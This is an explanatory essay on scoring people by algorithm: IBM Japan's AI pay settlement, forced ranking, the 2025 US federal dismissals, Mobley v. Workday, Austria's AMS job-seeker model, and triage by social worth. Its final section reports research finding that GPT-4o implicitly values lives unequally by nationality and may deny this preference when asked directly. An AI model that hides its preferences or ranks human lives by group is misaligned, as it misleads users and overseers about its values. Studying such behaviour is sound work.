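The two sides settled on 1 August 2024, almost five years after the announcement. HRD describes an order, but JMITU's *AI不当労働行為事件勝利和解* (2024), the union's statement that day, calls it a settlement, and IBM Japan did not admit to any wrongdoing in the terms the union published. The company agreed to:

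- disclose the titles of all the items the AI considers, of which there are 40 according to HRD;
- explain how these items relate to the factors in its own grading rules;
- show the AI's proposal, and explain it in specific terms, when the union questions a member's pay cut, missing rise or low rating;
- negotiate in good faith over any later doubts about the method.

The third promise is the most useful to an individual worker. If the AI proposed no pay rise and the manager gave none, the union can ask what the manager contributed to the decision. Houston's teachers knew their scores but could not check them, and Uber's drivers often did not know what they were accused of.

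The titles alone reveal much less because they don't show the weights. In the example of the insurance clerk, swapping the weights for speed and accuracy raised her score from 81.9 to 91.1 without changing the titles. The settlement does not require IBM Japan to publish the weights. The full terms, in JMITU's *AI不当労働行為事件都労委で勝利和解*, also forbid the union to pass the titles to third parties without good reason, which makes it harder for outside researchers to examine them. JMITU acknowledges that the criteria and the algorithm still need to be checked for validity.

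An Italian agreement shows how much the law can help a union at this stage. In March 2025 Konecta Italia, a call-centre company, signed the country's first company-level AI agreement with the communications union SLC-CGIL. Partnership on AI's *How an Italian trade union won AI protections for call center workers* credits the agreement to industry-wide bargaining and laws that require negotiation over new technology. JMITU could rely only on the general duty to bargain in good faith, and needed more than four years of proceedings to get a list of titles.

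### Forced ranking

JMITU also claims that IBM Japan's departments flag the 10% to 15% of their staff they consider weakest as low performers, to make them leave. The claim comes from a recruitment leaflet, and the union does not link the practice to Watson. General Electric used a similar method under Jack Welch, who ran the company from 1981 to 2001. Managers identified the bottom 10% of staff every year, and the company expected most of them to leave. Microsoft also had a similar system until 2013.

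Employers adopt forced ranking because managers otherwise tend to rate almost everybody as good. It requires managers to place a fixed share of employees in each rating category. This makes them differentiate between employees, but they have to do so even when everyone performs equally well.

Suppose a company scores 100 equally good workers every month, the scores are pure chance, and the bottom five are flagged as "low performers". Each worker has a 95% chance of avoiding a flag in any month, and a 54% chance (0.95^12) of avoiding one for the whole year. About 46 of the 100 workers will therefore be flagged at least once during the year. The table shows how many workers would collect one or more flags by chance if the company flagged five or ten a month.

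| Flags in a year | Five flagged each month | Ten flagged each month |
|---|---|---|
| At least one | 46 | 72 |
| At least two | 12 | 34 |
| At least three | 2 | 11 |

Requiring several flags before anyone faces a consequence helps a great deal when the company flags five people a month. If it flags ten a month, 11 good workers would still lose their jobs every year under a three-flag rule.

Real scores contain some information, and an employer can find out roughly how much by counting how many different people it flags. The company in this example gives 60 flags a year. If they fall on about 46 different people, the ranking does no better than a lottery. If the same five people get all 60, the scores reflect a lasting difference between those five and everyone else. The cause might be poor work, but it might also be that they work on the complaints line, where customers are always angrier.

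Forced ranking does further damage when every team has to fill its own quota. If a company has ten teams of ten people, and its ten weakest workers are split evenly between two of them, a quota of one dismissal per team removes only two of those ten workers. The other eight people dismissed are better workers than the eight of the weakest ten who stay.

Defenders of dismissing the lowest-rated workers each year can cite a 2005 simulation by Steven Scullen, Paul Bergey and Lynda Aiman-Smith, in which the practice noticeably improved a company's workforce. Most of the gain came in the first few years. After that, the company kept dismissing workers to meet the quota, but it had already removed most of the people it could easily replace with someone better.

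### The US federal dismissals of 2025

On Saturday 22 February 2025 the US Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, sent federal employees an email with the subject "What did you do last week?" It asked them to reply with about five bullet points by the end of Monday and to copy their managers. Elon Musk, who led the Trump administration's cost-cutting effort, the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), wrote on X that the government would treat silence as a resignation. As the Economic Policy Institute notes, the email contained no such threat, and recent OPM guidance had described replies to messages of this kind as voluntary.

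The departments of Defense, State, Homeland Security and Energy told their staff not to answer, according to Michigan Public (2025). On the Monday, OPM's acting director told agencies in a memo, *Guidance on Government-wide email What did you do last week?* (Ezell, 2025), to review the replies and evaluate the cases of people who had not replied. From 28 February the request became weekly. CBS News reported that people with secret work could now write that all their activities were sensitive. OPM dropped the exercise in August.

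NBC Bay Area cited three sources who said that a large language model would read the answers and determine whether each person's work was "mission-critical". *DOGE could use AI to assess federal employees's responses*, an article by Baio in The Independent, reports that Musk denied a language model would read them. These reports describe a plan and are not evidence that software chose anyone for dismissal. The plan would also have been a poor test of whether a job was needed, because five bullet points are a better measure of how well a person describes the job. A safety inspector whose week passed without an accident, for example, would have little to list.

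The evidence is stronger about people the government dismissed earlier that month without any such test. From mid-February, agencies dismissed about 25,000 probationary employees. Most were in their first year or two in a post, but some had worked for the government for much longer and had recently changed jobs. Probationers have little protection, but an agency is supposed to have a reason for dismissing them, such as poor performance or conduct. OPM supplied a template letter, and many agencies told people they were losing their jobs because of their performance.

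Unions and non-profit groups sued in San Francisco. Judge William Alsup found that OPM had directed the dismissals, although it had no power to dismiss other agencies' staff, and that the agencies had not assessed individuals' performance, although the letters implied they had. In March 2025 he ordered six departments to reinstate people. The Supreme Court suspended that order in April because the non-profit groups whose claims supported it did not have the right to sue. In his final ruling in September, Alsup declared OPM's directive unlawful but did not order reinstatement, partly because many of the people had found other work. Instead he told agencies to correct the personnel files and inform those affected in writing that their dismissal had not been based on performance.

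The correction mattered even though it did not restore anyone's job. Alsup had written in April that a false claim of poor performance injures a civil servant for the rest of their working life, since future employers will ask why the last job ended. The government had labeled these employees poor performers without any measure of their output, so it had judged them as people without judging their work.

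Wired reported in February 2025 that DOGE staff had gained access to the code of AutoRIF, an old Defense Department program that helps agencies carry out mass layoffs. Such a program follows published rules that rank employees by type of appointment, veteran status, length of service and performance. Under the rules at the time, an "outstanding" rating was worth 20 extra years of service and a "fully successful" one 12. An outstanding employee with five years in government was therefore credited with 25 and ranked above a fully successful colleague with 12, who was credited with 24. Employees could work out their own position, even if they disagreed with the weight given to ratings.

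### AI scores in company layoffs

Private employers in the United States do not have to publish the criteria they use to choose whom to lay off, so there is little public evidence of AI scores selecting people. The most quoted figures come from companies with a commercial interest in the subject. In 2025 Resume Builder, which helps people write job applications, surveyed 1,342 American managers. About 60% said they used AI for decisions about their staff, and two-thirds of that group used it for decisions about layoffs. A manager who asked ChatGPT to polish a dismissal letter and one who let it choose whom to dismiss could both have said yes, so the survey shows at most that managers use AI tools while making these decisions.

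The documented cases mostly concern whether people use AI, not what an AI concludes about them. Brian Armstrong, who runs the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, described one in a podcast in August 2025. He had told engineers to sign up for AI coding tools within a week and invited those who had not to a Saturday meeting. Some had a good reason, such as just having returned from a trip. He fired others who had no good reason.

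Coinbase's measure was crude, since opening an account doesn't show how good an engineer's code is. But Armstrong asked people why they had not complied before deciding, which is more than Uber did for most of the drivers in the Amsterdam case. The penalty was the weak part of the process, because people lost their jobs for adopting a tool a week late, regardless of the quality of their work.

Some employers have also begun to consider AI use in promotions. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that the consulting firm Accenture was tracking how often some senior employees logged in to its AI tools each week, and that regular use would matter for promotion to leadership roles. Log-ins are easy to count but also easy to inflate, and someone who gets an answer in one visit scores lower than someone who needs five.

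Meta's job cuts of early 2025 show how a ranking can affect people after they are dismissed, although as far as is known the cuts did not depend on AI. Mark Zuckerberg announced in January that the company would remove about 5% of its staff, the lowest performers, and in February it dismissed around 3,600 people. As in forced ranking, the company set the share to cut before it chose the people. Some of those dismissed said publicly that their recent reviews had been good. They had to look for work after Meta had publicly described everyone in that round as a low performer.

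### Mobley v. Workday

Workers in the United States usually have to rely on discrimination law to challenge a score in court. The leading case on AI concerns hiring, though the same statutes cover dismissal. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's human resources software, and every application failed. One rejection arrived before 2 a.m., less than an hour after he had applied.

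Mobley sued Workday, not the employers. Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025) notes that nobody alleges Workday would have been Mobley's employer. In 2024 Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, let the case proceed because Workday might have acted as the employers' agent by taking over part of their hiring decision. The reasoning resembles that of the EU court in the SCHUFA case, which was that a supplier can be held responsible for a decision its score largely determines.

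Lin dismissed the claim that Workday had discriminated on purpose, according to the University of Miami Law Review's *Help Wanted, Screened by Algorithms*. The remaining claim was *disparate impact*, which doesn't require proof of intent. Under this theory, a neutral practice is unlawful if it puts a protected group at a disadvantage without sufficient justification. If software recommended 300 of 1,000 male applicants and 200 of 1,000 women, the women's rate would be two-thirds of the men's. Federal guidelines treat anything below four-fifths as a warning sign. The employer would then have to show that the criterion was related to the job and necessary.

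A model can disadvantage older people without data on anyone's age. Maynard Nexsen's *Emerging Liability for AI-Driven Hiring Tools* gives examples of data that can stand in for protected traits: years of experience for age, gaps in employment for disability, and a university for race. A productivity score can have the same effect. If advisers who use a screen reader take longer on each call, a ranking by handling time will put them near the bottom.

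In May 2025 Lin let applicants over 40 join the age claim as a group, which may include millions of people. They had sought different jobs at companies that used the software in different ways (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025), but Lin found that they shared one question, whether Workday's recommendation system disadvantages people over 40. The answer may differ between employers, and Workday can ask the court to split up the group once the evidence has been gathered.

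In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using disparate impact to enforce civil rights law, and the guidance on algorithms that the employment regulator had cited in support of Mobley has disappeared, as Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports. Private lawsuits can continue, but the plaintiffs have to pay for the statistical work themselves. Workday also argued in January 2026 that the age discrimination statute doesn't let job applicants bring disparate impact claims. HR Dive notes that the federal appeals courts for the Seventh and Eleventh Circuits agree with Workday. Lin disagreed, and the age claim survived, along with claims about race, sex and disability. Existing employees have a stronger position, because the Supreme Court accepted in 2005 that they can bring disparate impact claims over age.

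Even then, an employer can defeat an age claim by showing that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age, which is easier than proving necessity. Speed or sales would often qualify. In a mass layoff, an employer that wants employees over 40 to sign away their age claims in return for severance pay must give them a list of the job titles and ages of the people it selected and those it kept in their unit. They can use the list to compare how often older and younger workers were selected, without seeing the algorithm.

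Discrimination law compares groups, so it does not cover a score that is equally inaccurate for every group. The 46 workers whom a random ranking flagged in a year would include men and women, young and old, roughly in proportion to their numbers, so none of them would have a disparate impact claim. In nearly every American state a private employer can dismiss people without a good reason unless a contract says otherwise, so those 46 could lose their jobs lawfully. An employer using a call-centre model that changed one verdict in ten at random would be equally protected from a disparate impact claim, even if an adviser could prove that the score was noise.

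## Austria's sorting of job seekers

Austria's public employment service, the Arbeitsmarktservice (AMS), finds vacancies for unemployed people and pays for training and job subsidies. From 2016 it developed software to predict each person's chance of finding work, and it planned to make all its counsellors use the predictions from January 2021. The system's official name was the Labour Market Opportunities Assistance System (AMAS), but Austrians know it better as the AMS algorithm.

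Unlike Amazon, Uber and Houston, which scored work that people had already done, AMAS predicted how many days a job seeker would work in the future, which is a proxy for economic value. The prediction was meant to guide how much help each person got.

### Predicting 90 days of work

The research company Synthesis Forschung built the model. *Das AMS-Arbeitsmarktchancen-Modell* (Holl, Kernbeiß and Wagner-Pinter, 2018) describes the method. The model estimated each person's short-term chance of having at least 90 days of unsubsidised work in the next seven months, and their long-term chance of having at least 180 days in the next two years. People with a short-term chance above 66% went into the high group, those with a long-term chance below 25% went into the low group, and everyone else went into the middle group.

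Both predictions came from logistic regression, a standard method for estimating the chance of a yes-or-no outcome. The model adds up a weight for each of a person's characteristics to get a total, *z*, and converts it into a chance, *p*, between 0 and 1:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

In the published short-term model, *z* starts at 0.10, which gives a chance of 52% if no other weights apply. This is the chance for an Austrian man under 30 who has only compulsory schooling and no health impairment, has worked in services, lives in a district with a good job market, was in work for at least three-quarters of the past four years and never registered as unemployed in that time. The table shows how his chance changes if he differs in one respect.

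| Difference from the base case | Weight | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Woman | −0.14 | 49% |
| Woman with care duties | −0.14 and −0.15 | 45% |
| Aged 30 to 49 | −0.13 | 49% |
| Aged 50 or over | −0.70 | 35% |
| Health impairment | −0.67 | 36% |
| Citizen of a country outside the EU | −0.05 | 51% |
| Completed apprenticeship | +0.28 | 59% |
| Worked less than three-quarters of the past four years | −0.74 | 35% |
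| Lives in one of the weakest types of district | −0.83 | 33% |
| Short spells of unemployment in at least three of the past four years | +1.98 | 89% |

A weight of −0.70 halves the odds of finding work, whatever the person's other characteristics. The surprising weight in the last row probably reflects seasonal workers, such as hotel staff who register as unemployed between seasons and then return to their jobs. The weights reflect correlations and do not show what causes unemployment. For example, someone who had attended a training course through AMS lost 0.21, presumably because the service tends to send people on courses when they are already struggling.

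The model used only three levels of education, so a school-leaving certificate and a doctorate counted the same. It left out motivation, debts, addiction and housing. There were 81,000 possible combinations of characteristics, and everyone with the same combination got the same estimated chance of finding work.

### What each group was to get

PPC Land reports that AMS wanted to place people in the high group quickly and give those in the middle group intensive support from its full range of services. People in the low group could use 90% to 95% of the support measures, but not the expensive specialist training. In its wording for clients, AMS said outside organisations would provide the more intensive individual support the low group needed. Its own counsellors would then have more time for the middle group and for finding people jobs, which it promised to keep doing for everyone.

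Among the 440,000 cases with complete records that Holl and colleagues examined, 4% would have started a spell of unemployment in the low group and 32% in the high group. The model recalculated people's chances as the months passed. After a year without success, 45% of the remaining cases were in the low group, and after two years 65% were.

Holl and colleagues report that 85% of the predictions for the low group at the start were correct, and 80% of those for the high group. These rates are less impressive than they sound. The low group consists of people with an estimated chance below 25% of reaching 180 days of work, so if those estimates are right on average, at least 75% of the predictions for this group will be correct. In about 2,600 of the roughly 17,600 cases in the low group, people worked for 180 days after all. In about 28,000 of the 141,000 cases in the high group, people did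 not reach 90 days, although the system had classed them as needing little help.

*Fairness in Algorithmic Profiling* independently tested the model on data about young job seekers in Vienna and found worse results. The model would put more than 30% of them in the wrong group.

### Two applicants

Suppose a man and a woman register as unemployed on the same day. Both are 35-year-old Austrians who completed an apprenticeship and live in a district with a strong job market. Both have worked steadily in shops for the past four years, apart from one short spell of unemployment. The woman looks after a small child.

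For the man, *z* = 0.10 − 0.13 + 0.28 + 0.65 = 0.90, where 0.65 is the weight for one earlier spell. His chance is 71%, which puts him in the high group. For the woman, we also subtract 0.14 for her sex and 0.15 for her child, which leaves 0.61. Her chance is 65%, which puts her in the middle group. Without the child, her chance would be 68% and she would be in the high group.

If the man also had a small child to look after, his chance would still be 71%, because the model counted care duties only for women. This is statistically defensible if fatherhood made no difference to men's employment in the data. But a single father who has to collect his daughter from nursery at three has the same problem with shift work as a single mother, and the model would not have counted it.

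In this example the lower score helps the woman, because the middle group was to get the most support. The published figures suggest that many women would have been in her position. At the start of unemployment, 74% of women and 58% of men were in the middle group, 21% of women and 39% of men were in the high group, and 5% of women and 3% of men were in the low group.

At the lower threshold, the same deduction would work against her. Holl and colleagues publish only the short-term model's weights, but suppose the long-term weights were similar. A man with a 27% chance would be in the middle group. A woman who differed from him only in sex and care duties would have a 22% chance and be in the low group, without access to the expensive training. So a weight that counts against women could get them more or less help, depending on which threshold they were near.

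### The defence and the critics

AMS argued that it should spend its limited budget where it would do the most good. Someone who will find a job within weeks does not need a course, and someone with very poor prospects might not find a job even after an expensive course. AMS therefore considered the money best spent on people between these two groups.

AMS's second argument was that its model described existing conditions in the labour market. Employers hire fewer people over 50 and would continue to do so if AMS removed age from its formula. This argument has some force, because a service can't direct extra help to disadvantaged people if it doesn't know who they are.

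AMS also stressed that counsellors made the decisions. Training slides from AMS (2020) call the score a "second opinion". *Ro 2021/04/0010-11* (2023), a ruling by Austria's Supreme Administrative Court (Verwaltungsgerichtshof), says the counsellor would discuss the score with the job seeker, choose the group and record any disagreement under the planned procedure. According to the slides, however, the counsellor did not make the final decision if an AMS rule set the group, as it did for young people, or if a further check gave a different result.

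The best-known criticism is *Algorithmic Profiling of Job Seekers in Austria* (Allhutter, Cech and colleagues, 2020), which analyses the technical and policy documents and questions whether the data and the model are neutral. People had to decide what counts as successful integration, where to set the thresholds and which characteristics to include, and these decisions reflected political goals, above all spending less per person.

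They also object to the use of past inequality to predict a person's future. If employers in 2015 turned away mothers because they expected them to miss work, mothers found fewer jobs that year, and the model converts this into a weight of −0.15. A mother who registers in 2021 then gets a lower predicted chance of finding work because of how employers treated other women. Even if the prediction is accurate, it is wrong to read it as a fact about her abilities, which a counsellor with a few minutes per client might easily do. If she then misses out on training and stays unemployed, her case adds to the data that support the weight.

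AMS could rightly reply that counsellors already make such guesses in their heads, without publishing the weights. Anyone can calculate the deduction for mothers only because the formula was published. But, as with the call-centre software, a bias in the model would have affected everyone it scored.

Allhutter and colleagues worked from documents, so they could not measure the system's effects on job seekers. The later test on young people in Vienna confirmed that the model was biased by sex, but in an unexpected direction. It tended to put women in the high group by mistake, where they would have got less help than they needed. The test covered only young people in one city, and the errors might differ for women over 50.

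### Five years in court

On 16 August 2020 Austria's data protection authority banned the system from the start of 2021 unless AMS found a proper legal basis for it by then. The authority argued that a public body needs a law that specifically allows profiling, since combining known facts into a prediction creates new information about a person. It also thought the score could amount to an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR, because only internal guidelines gave counsellors the final say, and some counsellors might simply follow the score.

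AMS appealed, and on 18 December 2020 the Federal Administrative Court lifted the ban. It held that the law on the employment service already allowed AMS to use these data to judge people's prospects, with or without software, and that the guidelines and training left the decision to counsellors.

The authority took the case to the Supreme Administrative Court, which waited for the EU Court of Justice to rule on SCHUFA's credit scores and overturned the lower court's judgment two weeks later, on 21 December 2023. The court disagreed with the authority about the legal basis, reasoning that AMS gives advice and pays for courses as a service, that nobody has a legal right to a particular course, and that the law describes the task and lists the permitted data clearly enough.

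On Article 22, the court followed the SCHUFA ruling and held that calculating a job seeker's chance of finding work is an automated decision if it largely determines which group the person is put in, even when a counsellor formally decides. The employment service law contains no rule permitting such a decision, so the outcome depended on how much counsellors relied on the score. The lower court had to hear the case again because it had not established this.

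On 1 September 2025 the Federal Administrative Court decided in favour of AMS for the second time. According to PPC Land, it found that counsellors always interviewed people before assessing them and had to depart from the score when they disagreed with it. The software could not overwrite their corrections, and managers tracked how often counsellors made changes so they could step in if someone accepted every score. Each regional office had a person who checked implausible results.

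The judges relied mostly on the safeguards AMS had set up, since the system had run only as a voluntary pilot. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal had been stricter with Uber, which could not rely on its protocols alone, partly because Uber had already closed the accounts, while the Austrian authority had banned a system before its full introduction. Still, a rule requiring counsellors to use their own judgment is weak evidence that they will do so.

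Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025) notes that the court did not allow an ordinary appeal, which left the authority only an extraordinary one. VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm* reports that AMS had already deleted everything connected with the system in autumn 2020 because of the ban, losing an investment of about €2.5 million. Johannes Kopf, who runs AMS, said that despite the win it would not revive the project and that today one would probably use AI instead of regression.

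### Poland's three profiles

Poland had sorted its unemployed in a similar way since 2014. Staff at local labour offices asked each person 24 questions, and software scored the answers on how far the person was from the labour market and how ready they were to work. The scores put people into one of three profiles. The first received mainly job offers and the second a wide range of support. The third, for people with the most serious difficulties, had access to very little.

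In Poland, too, the clerk could change the result. The Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, reported in 2015 that clerks had done so in 0.58% of cases. They probably had no time or did not want to justify a change to their superiors, though the software may have been right nearly every time. AMS had planned to monitor whether counsellors simply accepted the scores, which is an advantage over the Polish system. However, monitoring can only show that a counsellor accepts every score, and a manager would still have to decide whether the counsellor was lazy or the scores were good.

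Poland's human rights commissioner challenged the system, and in June 2018 the Constitutional Tribunal struck down the rule behind it because a minister's regulation determined which personal data the offices collected for profiling. The constitution requires parliament to decide this by statute. Parliament could have passed such a statute, but the government abolished profiling in 2019.

The Polish courts ruled on who may authorise the data collection, and the Austrian courts on whether a human makes the decision. Neither decided whether people with poor prospects should get less help. The Polish judges would have accepted a statute that listed the 24 questions, and the Austrian judges would have accepted a counsellor putting people in the low group after a long conversation.

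### Less help, more help, or neither

The case for giving the low group less depends on how much courses help, which a person's chance of finding work does not show. Suppose a course raises that chance from 80% to 82% in the high group, from 45% to 55% in the middle group and from 15% to 25% in the low group. A hundred course places would then put two more people in work if they went to the high group, and ten more if they went to either of the others. On these numbers it makes sense to give the high group fewer courses, but there is no reason to favour the middle group over the low one.

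*Die Eignung des AMS-Profiling als Instrument für einen effektiveren Einsatz arbeitsmarktpolitischer Maßnahmen* (Eppel, Huemer and colleagues, 2022), a study by the Austrian Institute of Economic Research, examined whether AMS's plan would work. It was written for the Vienna Chamber of Labour and the trade union federation, which both represent workers. *Algorithmic Profiling*, an evaluation from the institute, found that moving resources from the low to the middle group would not bring the expected gains in efficiency. It found no systematic evidence that programmes work less well for people with low predicted prospects than for those with medium ones. This removes the main justification for the plan, which AMS had defended on grounds of efficiency.

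The finding does not show that the low group should get more, but if courses work equally well for both groups, need is a good way to choose between them, and people who are unlikely to find work without help need it more. The choice is harder if courses work less well for the low group. If a course raised that group's chance of finding work only from 15% to 17%, giving it a hundred places would lead to two extra people in work instead of ten, and eight others would stay unemployed because of that choice. People who give priority to the worst off might accept some loss of this kind, but few would accept it however large it was.

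Austrian law requires AMS, the public employment service, to use its money economically and to offer suitable support to groups at particular risk of unemployment.

A third approach is to allocate courses by how much a particular course would help a particular person, rather than by the predicted chance. This is fairer but harder to calculate. AMS can observe whether someone finds work after a course but not whether the same person would have found it anyway, so it has to compare similar people who did and did not attend. The estimates become unreliable when the groups are small. They also depend on what counts as help. Under the long-term measure, someone who goes from no work to 170 days in two years counts as a failure, just like someone who never worked.

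Suppose a 58-year-old woman with a bad back asks for a bookkeeping course. A counsellor could refuse because the course rarely helps people in her position. She could dispute this by pointing to others who benefited, or by explaining that she used to keep the accounts for her brother's shop. But the counsellor might also refuse because people in her position rarely find work. Her arguments about the course would then make no difference, because she would still be unlikely to find work even if the course doubled her chance from 10% to 20%. She would be refused for her low economic value, although the course might help her as much as anyone else.

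## Ranking people by worth in medicine, and by language models

Doctors had to choose whom to help long before employment services used software to make such choices. In Seattle in the 1960s, a committee openly considered candidates' jobs and incomes when deciding who would get a life-saving treatment. The medical profession later rejected the committee's criteria, and researchers now test whether language models use similar ones.

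### The Seattle committee

Before 1960, people whose kidneys failed permanently soon died. Dialysis machines could clean their blood, but each session damaged the blood vessels it used, so treatment could not go on for long. Belding Scribner, a doctor at the University of Washington, solved this problem in 1960 by leaving a Teflon tube in the patient's arm, and patients could now live for years with regular sessions. The Seattle Artificial Kidney Center opened in 1962 with places for only a handful of people, and a year of treatment cost more than a typical American family earned.

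Doctors first ruled out the candidates they considered medically unsuitable, including children and people over 45. A second committee then chose among the rest. Its seven anonymous members were a lawyer, a minister, a banker, a housewife, a state official, a labour leader and a surgeon. The doctors gave them no rules for choosing. The members decided to accept only residents of Washington State, whose taxes had helped pay for the research. They then considered each candidate's age, sex, marriage, dependants, income, savings, education, job, emotional stability, past achievements and prospects.

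The public learned about the committee from *They Decide Who Lives, Who Dies*, an article by the journalist Shana Alexander in Life magazine on 9 November 1962. In one discussion she described, the surgeon took a businessman's church work as a sign of good character, and the housewife added that it would help him keep to the treatment. The labour leader compared the candidates' wives by their chances of remarrying. Savings could count against a man because his widow would be less likely to need public support.

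In 1968 David Sanders, a psychiatrist, and Jesse Dukeminier, a law professor, accused the committee of measuring candidates by its own middle-class values. They wrote, "The Pacific Northwest is no place for a Henry David Thoreau with bad kidneys." Thoreau, a writer who lived alone in a cabin and had little money, would have done badly on most of the criteria.

Some philosophers defended social criteria. Nicholas Rescher argued in 1969 that society invests a scarce treatment in a patient and may consider the return, including the patient's likely contributions. James Childress argued in 1970 for choosing at random among everyone the treatment could help. He doubted that anyone could compare the value of whole lives, and thought that a rejected patient could accept bad luck more easily than being judged less worthy.

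In October 1972, with the argument still unsettled, Congress ended the shortage by extending Medicare, the public health insurance for older people, to people of any age with permanent kidney failure. Coverage began in July 1973. According to *The Grand Challenge of Nephrology*, this was the first time treatment for a specific disease became an entitlement. Eligibility still depended on work, because the patient, a spouse or a parent had to have paid into Social Security for long enough, but nearly everyone qualified.

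### Chance of benefit and social worth

Triage rules now generally leave out social and personal features, as *What if some patients are more “important” than others?* points out in its account of the Seattle committee. They rank patients by how much the treatment is likely to help them. A doctor who gives the last intensive care bed to a patient with a 60% chance of surviving, rather than to one with a 10% chance, expects to save more lives and has not judged either patient as a person. A ranking by social worth compares what patients do for other people, so a banker and an unemployed man with the same illness would have different chances of getting the bed.

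It is harder to tell whether doctors are ranking patients by worth when social facts affect the chance of benefit. Stanley Shaldon, who treated early dialysis patients at the Royal Free Hospital in London, thought that those best suited to it had a stable marriage, their own home, private transport and sufficient income, according to *Harveian Oration 2025*. These resemble Seattle's criteria, but Shaldon considered them signs that a patient could cope with years of demanding treatment. A hospital can check whether that is its real reason by removing the obstacle. If it pays for taxis and still prefers patients who own cars, it has some reason other than whether they can reach the clinic.

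Social criteria have also survived where dialysis is still scarce. *Disparities in dialysis allocation*, an audit covering 2008 to 2012, describes a Cape Town hospital committee that had 152 dialysis places and considered a social worker's assessment of each patient's psychological and social circumstances. The Western Cape government adopted guidelines that sort patients into three priority groups using medical and social factors. Unlike in Seattle, patients and laypeople helped write the criteria, the government published them, and patients can appeal, according to *Use of the ‘Accountability for Reasonableness’ Approach to Improve Fairness*.

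Usefulness to others can also matter in an emergency. In 2020 the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and colleagues recommended in the New England Journal of Medicine that health workers get priority for Covid-19 care because they are hard to replace and treat other patients. They denied that this made anyone more worthy. Priority on these grounds lasts only as long as the emergency.

### The ventilator plans of 2020

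In March 2020, American hospitals feared running out of ventilators, and disability groups examined the states' plans for rationing them. The groups complained about Alabama's plan on 24 March, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. The plan included a 2010 document that allegedly let hospitals deny ventilators to people with "profound mental retardation" or "moderate to severe dementia". It also appeared to treat age as a possible ground for exclusion, according to the US Department of Health and Human Services announcement *OCR Reaches Early Case Resolution With Alabama* (2020).

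The department's civil rights office resolved the case on 8 April. Alabama had published new guidelines in February, but the 2010 criteria were still on some state websites and it was unclear whether they could still apply. The state agreed to remove them, to say publicly that they were not in effect, and not to single out disabilities or use age cut-offs in future guidelines. The office made no finding of liability, so the case did not establish that the criteria were unlawful. Its director, Roger Severino, said that people with disabilities "have equal worth and dignity" and should not get lower priority because of a supposedly lower quality of life.

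Alabama's criteria were easy to reject because an intellectual disability does not in itself stop a ventilator from working. Pennsylvania's plan was less blunt, but complainants alleged that it lowered patients' priority for listed impairments and scored patients on existing disabilities without assessing them individually, according to HHS (2020). DREDF's *Resolution of Federal Civil Rights Complaint Raises the Bar* (2020) reports that disability groups filed nearly a dozen such complaints and that HHS's civil rights office resolved one against Tennessee in June.

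Even an individual assessment can disadvantage disabled people. Doctors often estimate a patient's chance of survival with an organ failure score that depends partly on whether the patient can speak clearly and follow instructions. Someone who has never been able to speak gets a worse score, although their inability to speak has no bearing on their lungs. Tennessee's revised plan recognised that hospitals might have to adjust the score for such patients.

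The definition of benefit also matters. Health economists often measure it in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), calculated by multiplying each year of life by a weight from 0 for death to 1 for full health. Suppose two patients each have a 60% chance of surviving with a ventilator and would then live for 30 years. One would be in full health. The other uses a wheelchair, which the scale weights at 0.7. The expected benefit is 0.6 × 30 × 1 = 18 QALYs for the first and 0.6 × 30 × 0.7 = 12.6 for the second. The ventilator works equally well for both, so the whole difference comes from the lower value the scale places on the second patient's later life.

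QALYs are useful for comparing treatments. If the weight for using a wheelchair were 1, an operation that let people walk again would appear to have no benefit. The same weights become a problem when a hospital uses them to decide who should survive. In 2024 the health department adopted a rule that bars the providers it funds from denying disabled people equal treatment because a measure places less value on extending their lives.

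Software can also rank patients by money when its designers mean to rank them by need. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues reported in Science on a program that American hospitals used to select patients for extra care. It used each patient's predicted cost as a measure of how ill they were, and gave higher scores to patients expected to cost more. Because the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, the program gave the Black patients lower scores. Correcting this would have raised the Black share of the patients selected for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

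### Exchange rates between lives

A language model has no explicit formula for comparing people, so researchers have to infer one from its answers. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave models pairs of outcomes, such as saving different numbers of people from two countries, and asked which they preferred, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They asked each question with the outcomes in both orders, because models without a clear preference often pick the same letter every time.

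They then assumed that each outcome has a *utility*, a number for how strongly the model favours it, which varies randomly around a mean. The chance that the model chooses *x* over *y* is

*P* = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

where μ is the mean utility, σ² is its variance, and Φ turns the result into a probability using the normal distribution. If the means differ by 1 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose *x* 84% of the time. The researchers looked for the means and variances that best fitted all the answers. The fit improved as models became more capable. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples were circular, with *x* preferred to *y*, *y* to *z* and *z* to *x*.

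For each nationality, they fitted a curve to the utility of saving *N* people:

*U*(*N*) = *a* ln(*N*) + *b*

An exchange rate is the number of people from one country who must be saved to match the utility of saving one person from another. If *a* is 1 for both countries and *b* is 2.3 higher for Japan than for the United States, saving one Japanese person has the same utility as saving e^2.3, or about 10, Americans. Mazeika and colleagues reported roughly this rate for OpenAI's GPT-4o. They noted that the model may deny having any such preference if asked directly.

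The full order ran from Nigerians, Pakistanis and Indians at the top to Germans, Britons and Americans at the bottom. This is nearly the reverse of a ranking by national income, so GPT-4o was not favouring the people who produce or earn the most.

The size of these rates is unreliable, partly because of the logarithm. If *a* were 0.5 instead of 1, the same gap of 2.3 would give a rate of about 100. A model that hardly responds to the number of people saved can therefore seem to value one nationality far more than another, even if its preference is slight.

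The rates also depend on the question. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) repeated the comparison of 11 countries with GPT-4o, using an answer scale with a neutral midpoint. The model chose "No preference" for every pair. Removing the midpoint produced a ranking of countries again. The original question also leaves open what happens to the people in the other option. In a rerun with the study's code, GPT-4o's rate was about six Americans per Japanese person. Stating that the people in the other option would die reduced it to 1.7.

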